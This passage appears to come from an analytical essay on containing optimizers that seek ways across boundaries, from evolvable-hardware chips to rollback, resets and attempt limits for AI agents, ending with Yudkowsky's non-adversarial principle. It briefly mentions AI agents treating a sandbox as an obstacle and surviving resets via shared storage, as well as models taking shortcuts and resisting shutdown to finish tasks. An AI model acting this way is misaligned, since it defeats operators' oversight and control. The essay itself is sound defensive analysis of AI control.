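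The estimate of p must also be right. Multiplying the six probabilities assumes that the steps fail for separate reasons. If one administrator's password is enough for all six steps, and the intruder has a 50% chance of getting it, the plan works half the time rather than once in 64. And if the intruder can keep each step once it has worked, the six steps no longer have to succeed in a row.

### Chips that a bad design cannot damage

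In Thompson's experiment, F was practically zero because no circuit could damage the chip. Thompson explains that every internal connection on this type of chip carries signals in only one direction, so no configuration can join two outputs. The algorithm could therefore load any string of bits without checking it first.

Other reconfigurable chips were easier to damage. In *FPGA Viruses*, Hadzic, Udani and Smith deliberately loaded harmful configurations onto an ordinary chip from another manufacturer, and in several trials this destroyed the chip. They tested one family of chips but expected other manufacturers' products to have the same weakness. Mistakes can be dangerous too. In a set of slides, the engineer Viraj Perera warns that a chip may accept a file made for a different model, and recommends that software check the file's label before loading it.

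Haddow and van Remortel's *From Here to There* describes two ways manufacturers ruled out illegal configurations. The series that included Thompson's chip had cells that nobody could configure illegally. In a later series, users had no direct access to the wiring during evolution.

Paul Layzell, who also worked at Sussex, had to build in this protection himself. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) describes a test board whose roughly 1,500 electronic switches allow some 10⁴²⁰ different circuits. Some of these would destroy the board, for example by connecting the power lines to each other. He considered having software check each circuit, but there were so many dangerous ones that the risk of missing some was too high. A limit on the total current would have rejected many harmless circuits.

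He limited the voltage instead. Each switch has a resistance of more than 50 ohms and can carry about 25 milliamps, and any short circuit has to pass through at least two switches. At 2.5 volts, the current through them is therefore at most

2.5 V / (2 × 50 Ω) = 25 mA.

This protects the switches from every possible circuit, including those nobody has thought of, which a list of forbidden circuits would miss. It doesn't protect every component a researcher might plug into the board, since some burn out at much lower currents. Layzell's first experiment also ran at 2.8 volts, which allows 28 milliamps by the same calculation. The figures are approximate, so the board may have had some margin, but the guarantee applies only within the limit.

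A target that cannot break also lets an optimizer keep trying, which is what Thompson and Layzell wanted. But if an optimizer is supposed to stay out of a system, harmless failures are reassuring only if something else limits the number of attempts or the harm from a successful one.

### Stopping at the first sign of trouble

Few computer systems have a physical limit as simple as Layzell's, so their designers need other ways to make failures contained, reversible, easy to check and useless to later attempts.

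Stopping a system as soon as something looks wrong mainly makes failures easy to check, because people notice when a machine stops. Kernel panics, halted graphics processors and the shutdowns that TRITON triggered are examples.

The stop replaces a possible takeover with an outage, which still does damage. In the earlier invented example, a success did 1,000 units of harm and a damaging failure did 20, so preventing one takeover would be worth up to 50 outages. Stopping is usually the better outcome, but not if the attacker wants an outage or if stopping is dangerous, as it would be for an aircraft's flight controls.

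A stop can also come too late. Hadzic and colleagues suggest measuring a chip's current just after loading a configuration and cutting the power if the current is too high. Sensors can react within a few microseconds, but the chip still receives a short pulse of current. The method also works poorly for faults that begin only once the chip is running, because its normal current also varies then.

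### Undoing what the attempt did

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state, but the means of undoing an action often have to be prepared in advance. Once an agent has deleted a database, the information needed to rebuild it is gone. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore divides each of an agent's tools into three parts. The first saves whatever an undo would need, the second carries out the action, and the third can reverse it. Sending an email or making a payment cannot be reversed, so the system holds such actions back until agents with earlier claims have finished.

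In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) measured how well a similar approach works. Atomix groups an agent's actions into transactions, sets of changes that should take effect together or not at all. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the bookings go through immediately, because it can cancel them, but keeps the email in a queue. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the others and discards the email.

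In one test, agents handled requests for an online shop while the researchers made 30% of tool calls go wrong. With Atomix, agents completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving stray or duplicate changes. With most of the alternatives, they completed at most two, but they completed 16 when they restarted from saved checkpoints.

These two methods differed in how they handled emails. The researchers ran 500 trials in which a workflow failed or became invalid and its email should not have gone out.

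| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undoing earlier steps after a failure | 400 |
| Restarting from checkpoints | 200 |
| Atomix, with email mislabelled | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two other methods matched Atomix's score of zero but needed more custom code for each tool. The mislabelled version shows how much the result depends on someone correctly identifying which actions are irreversible.

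The faults in these tests were breakdowns and conflicts, not exploits. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that Atomix protects only actions that pass through it, and an exploit uses a route that designers neglected. According to *Parallax* (2026), rollback in general works within a system's own domain but is not guaranteed to reverse effects on other systems. Rollback is therefore least dependable for the effects that a boundary-crossing attempt is meant to have.

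Irreversible effects are also common among the tools that agents use. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools into five classes by whether someone could undo their effects. Of the 203 tools that change anything, they labelled 115, or 57%, irreversible. The labels are drafts, and the figures don't reflect how often agents use each tool. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with help from an AI, he agreed with only 75, and rated 67 of the other 73 tools as harder to undo than their draft labels indicated.

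Even a successful rollback can do damage. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, and then another edit changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the later edit in all four versions of the test. A program that merged the changes removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the program left the file alone so that a person could decide. In a database test, deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row that had been added later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing it with its earlier state would not have revealed the loss.

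A rollback cannot make people forget what they have read, so Waghmare and Sufi count an action as fully restorable only if nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state. The earlier state must also be on record, and whoever is responsible for the agent must have the authority to restore it.

When an action cannot be undone, a system can ask a person before taking it. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rule would have paused the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks traceable to a particular action, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes data. Both rules would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per harmless run. The first rule did better only because it treated visiting a web page as a possible way to leak data. Because the runs were recorded, the experiment could not show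 whether people would have made the right decisions.

### Separation, resets and limits on tries

Separating systems keeps failures contained, and an early robot experiment at Sussex separated them almost completely. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) evolved a controller to keep a robot away from walls. During evolution, the robot's wheels spun in the air while a computer calculated where the robot would have gone and supplied the controller with matching sonar echoes. The researchers chose this setup for convenience, but it also made failures harmless, because a bad controller could only hit a simulated wall. After 35 generations, the controller also avoided walls in a real arena.

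Good simulations can be hard to build. Thompson and colleagues note that for robots that rely on vision, testing in the real world is simpler and faster. But systems on real equipment are often not fully separated, because they share resources. Hadzic and colleagues warn that an overloaded chip can leave too little current for other devices in the same computer, and that its heat can make them unstable. Designers tend to ignore such interactions.

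Resetting a system between runs is meant to leave nothing for later attempts. Thompson's equipment sent the chip a reset signal before each trial to clear anything left by the previous circuit. A reset for an AI agent has to cover more, including the agent itself and things outside it such as shared storage, as the surviving messages of OpenAI's agents showed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that designers can always roll back an agent's context, the text it is working from, by cutting off the later part, but can only partly roll back the outside world.

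Some designers of rollback systems let the agent keep what it has learned. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a tool that returns agents to an earlier state "carrying a lesson about what went wrong". This is sensible for ordinary work, because the agent can avoid repeating a mistake. But if the agent is trying to cross a boundary, each rollback repairs the damage and lets it try again with better information.

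Limiting the number of attempts helps, because what one attempt leaves behind matters less if few others can follow. A bank card that locks after three wrong PINs gives a thief three guesses at 10,000 possible codes, or a 0.03% chance if the code is random. But the limit applies to each card, so a thief with 1,000 cards has a 26% chance of unlocking at least one. Similarly, a limit on each AI agent does little if thousands of copies are running. The system must also recognize an attempt to count it, which is easy for a wrong PIN but hard for an exploit that looks like ordinary use. A limit also lets anyone who can enter wrong guesses lock out the rightful owner.

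### Should the search be running at all?

These measures are meant to limit the consequences if an optimizer looks for a way across a boundary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Non-Adversarial Principle* that designers of advanced AI should build systems that never come into conflict with their operators, rather than plan for such attempts. Under this principle, a design has already failed if the system starts searching for a way to outwit people, even if the search finds nothing.

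Designers can block only the routes they think of, while a capable search may consider others, so they could hardly be confident that they had blocked everything. Whatever happens inside the computer also follows from choices the designers made, so an attempted escape should surprise them and send them looking for the assumption that was wrong. On this view, a clean failure is a symptom of a fault that may later produce better attempts, and the zero in the expected-harm formula does not account for those.

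Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* gives designers two acceptable options: align the AI well enough that they would not mind if its search succeeded, or avoid running the search in that domain. Ensuring that a bad search finds nothing is only a second line of defence.

The principle also raises a problem for the safety measures themselves, which can set an AI against its programmers. Yudkowsky's 2017 page *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* recommends asking how to avoid this with every measure. To an agent that cares only about finishing its task, a lock or a shutdown is another obstacle to get around, as the sandbox was for OpenAI's agents.

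The main reply is that nobody can yet guarantee that such a search is absent. *Non-Adversarial Principle* itself calls this "a major open problem", because useful searches tend to contain unwanted ones. A clever enough agent looking for ways to fetch coffee will also look for ways to avoid being switched off, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. The shortcuts that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues recorded in current models are a milder form of the problem. The principle also cannot help against human attackers, because nobody designed them.

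Both aims are necessary because better design reduces the number of attempts, and containment reduces the harm from those that still occur. Yudkowsky's principle allows for this. He compares containment to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build even though they don't plan for the core to melt down.

The two approaches differ more over what to do after a blocked attempt. Someone who relies on containment may record it as a success and carry on, while the principle calls for finding out why the system tried. Investigating takes time and will sometimes find nothing wrong. The principle is also harder to apply in a cybersecurity test, where people have asked the AI to look for exploits and an alert may seem normal, as the one on 27 June did to OpenAI's staff.
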